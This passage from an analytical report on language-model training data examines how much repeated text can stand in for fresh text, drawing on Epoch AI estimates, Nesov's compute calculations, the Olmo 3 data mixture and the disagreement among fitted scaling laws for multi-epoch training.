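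Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, keeps the estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 tokens and says developers could still use up public human text before 2030. Villalobos and colleagues had judged that images and video were too scarce to prevent a shortage, but the newer report suggests that they might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves useful abilities as much as text does. Reasoning training takes a lot of compute but little human text. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model on trillions of generated tokens that started from tens of millions of human ones. As more compute goes into such training, forecasts that assume all compute needs fresh text will predict a shortage too early.

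### Nesov's calculations

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, allowed for much more repetition. In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, he assumed 100 trillion tokens and 20 epochs, for a total of 2,000 trillion training tokens. To choose a TPP ratio, he compared several scaling studies. At about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, DeepSeek's results implied 12 TPP, Meta's implied 41, and Imbue's implied 154. He concluded that the best ratio for larger runs could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

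Nesov extended Meta's trend to get about 70 tokens per parameter, then doubled it because the best runs with many epochs in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments had more than the usual 20. This gave a model with 13 trillion parameters and a training run of 1.6 × 10^29 FLOPs. He estimated that the run would take 15 million Nvidia B200 chips six months, at a cost of about $800 billion.

The weakest step is the doubling. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the 2023 runs, the best ratio for fresh text at 2 × 10^19 FLOPs was about 79 TPP, so the 30 to 40 TPP that Nesov noticed in runs with 20 to 60 epochs is not good evidence that repetition raises the ratio. He also assumed that five epochs are about as good as fresh text and that about 15 are still useful, but under the exponential formula 20 epochs count as only 12. His run would then be equivalent to a fresh-text run of about 9 × 10^28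 FLOPs, which is less than the compute it uses.

By 2026, Nesov thought that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls when data are repeated. He considered a training run of 5 × 10^29 FLOPs for a mixture-of-experts model that uses one thirtieth of its parameters on each token. He estimated the best ratio for fresh text at 240 tokens per active parameter, so the run would need 4,500 trillion tokens. That is 25 times the 180 trillion he thought developers might find, and half of those 180 trillion would not be text. From small experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, he concluded that the remedy was to train a model five times as large for five epochs. That model would have 93 trillion active parameters and fewer than 10 training tokens for each, counting repeats.

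This run is so large mostly because of the lower ratio. With 180 trillion unique tokens and five epochs, the formula gives 2 × 10^28 FLOPs at 240 TPP and 5 × 10^29 at 9.7. Nesov warned that measurements at about 10^19 FLOPs are weak evidence about a run ten orders of magnitude larger.

### What developers disclose

Public records make it hard to check how much training data developers repeat. Epoch AI's table of released models lists nearly all of them at exactly one epoch, including Chinchilla, which repeated some of its data. Epoch AI lists LLaMA-65B at 1.09 epochs, which it calculated from sampling rates Meta published. According to a note on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, the last trillion tokens could be new data or part of a second epoch.

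*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives much more detail. The 7-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch on a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion. But the mixture already contained repeats:

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
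| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

Code, mathematics and LaTeX papers alone account for at least 420 billion repeated tokens, or 7% of the mixture. The web pages add more, because some were used several times even though the average was 0.55 passes. The team first removed three quarters of the web documents as duplicates, so that any remaining repetition would be deliberate. It then sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality, dropped the worst and used the best up to seven times. In one example, it discarded the bottom 40% and used the top 5% seven times.

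The limit of seven came from experiments. The largest in the project's data work used 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so the limit may not hold for much larger models. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports that the most damaging number of repeats changes with model size, following a power law.

Forecasts usually multiply a filtered stock by a number of epochs, as if developers repeated all of it equally. The Olmo team instead left out at least two thirds of its web pages and repeated the best ones. The stock may also be smaller than forecast. After filtering and deduplication, Common Crawl, the archive of web pages behind most open data sets, yielded 8.14 trillion tokens of English. That is 6% of the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the archive in all languages. A stock of 100 trillion therefore depends on other languages and on pages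 that Common Crawl has not collected. For a developer limited to Olmo's full pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, four epochs at 40 tokens per parameter would support only 2 × 10^26 FLOPs, less than half of Grok 4's compute.

### From 10^19 to 10^28 FLOPs

The 2026 experiments on dividing compute between model size and epochs used up to about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs. The four-epoch run in the first example is almost nine orders of magnitude larger. It also uses over two million times as much compute as the largest controlled comparison of four epochs with one, in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model with 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs.

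The laws fitted to these experiments disagree widely when extended to that example, with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens. By the C4 constants, three more passes would lower the loss by 0.0066 nats if the repeats were as good as fresh text. The table compares this with the penalties from Lovelace and colleagues, and uses the same C4 constants to find the best epoch count:

| Penalty law | Constants fitted to | Penalty for four epochs (nats) | Best epoch count |
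|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | Muennighoff and colleagues' runs | 0.0009 | 9 |
| One parameter | FineWeb, weight decay 1.0 | 0.0021 | 5 |
| One parameter | FineWeb, weight decay 0.1 | 0.0069 | 2 |
| Four parameters | FineWeb, weight decay 0.1 | 0.67 | 1 |

When the model and its text grow together, the one-parameter penalty stays the same but the benefit of more text shrinks. Doubling both cuts the benefit by about a fifth, so a penalty that is negligible in a small run can cancel the gain in a huge one. To predict whether four epochs would help, a researcher would have to know the penalty to within a few thousandths of a nat, and most fits to small models have larger errors than that.

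The four-parameter penalty also grows by 40% each time the model and its text double, so it becomes about 180 times as large over the 15 doublings from 250 million parameters to 10 trillion. For Nesov's 2026 run, the penalty is about 13 nats. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the law must fail somewhere between those sizes, and it already overestimated the harm to the 8.7-billion-parameter model. Other kinds of law have the same problem. Qin and colleagues' formula implies that, for a model with 10 trillion parameters, unlimited repetition would be worth at most a tenth of the original data set, but their largest model had only 600 million parameters.

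The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 10^24 FLOPs to train. Two runs of that size, one on fresh text and one on four passes over a quarter as much text, would reduce the extrapolation from more than six orders of magnitude in compute to four.
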